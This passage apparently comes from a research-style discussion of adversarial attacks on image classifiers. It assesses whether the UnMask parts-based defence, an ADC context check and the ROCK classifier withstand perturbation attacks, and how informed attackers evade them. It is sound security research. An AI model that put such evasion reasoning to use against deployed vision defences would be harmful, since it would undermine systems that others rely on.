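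The parts also aren't independent, because the extractor is itself a neural network that finds them all using the same early layers. One perturbation can therefore affect many parts at once. Freitas and colleagues trained the extractor on clean part outlines and did nothing to make it resist attacks. Even MI-FGSM, aimed only at the classifier, clearly lowered UnMask's corrected accuracy.

Evidence from a related defence also counts against the argument. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a check on whether the objects in a scene fit together. In most cases, their attacks fooled the object detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the check more than 80% of the time. They had expected such attacks to work when neural networks both extract the context and check it. UnMask uses a neural network to extract parts but compares them with a fixed formula. This formula has no learned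 weights to exploit, but it is public, so an informed attacker knows exactly which combinations of parts will pass.

Freitas and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, and no one appears to have since published a test of UnMask against an attacker who knows both. The closest evidence comes from ROCK, the parts-based classifier, which lost most of its accuracy to tiny perturbations under attacks designed with knowledge of how it works. UnMask might hold up better, because an attacker would have to fool two networks.
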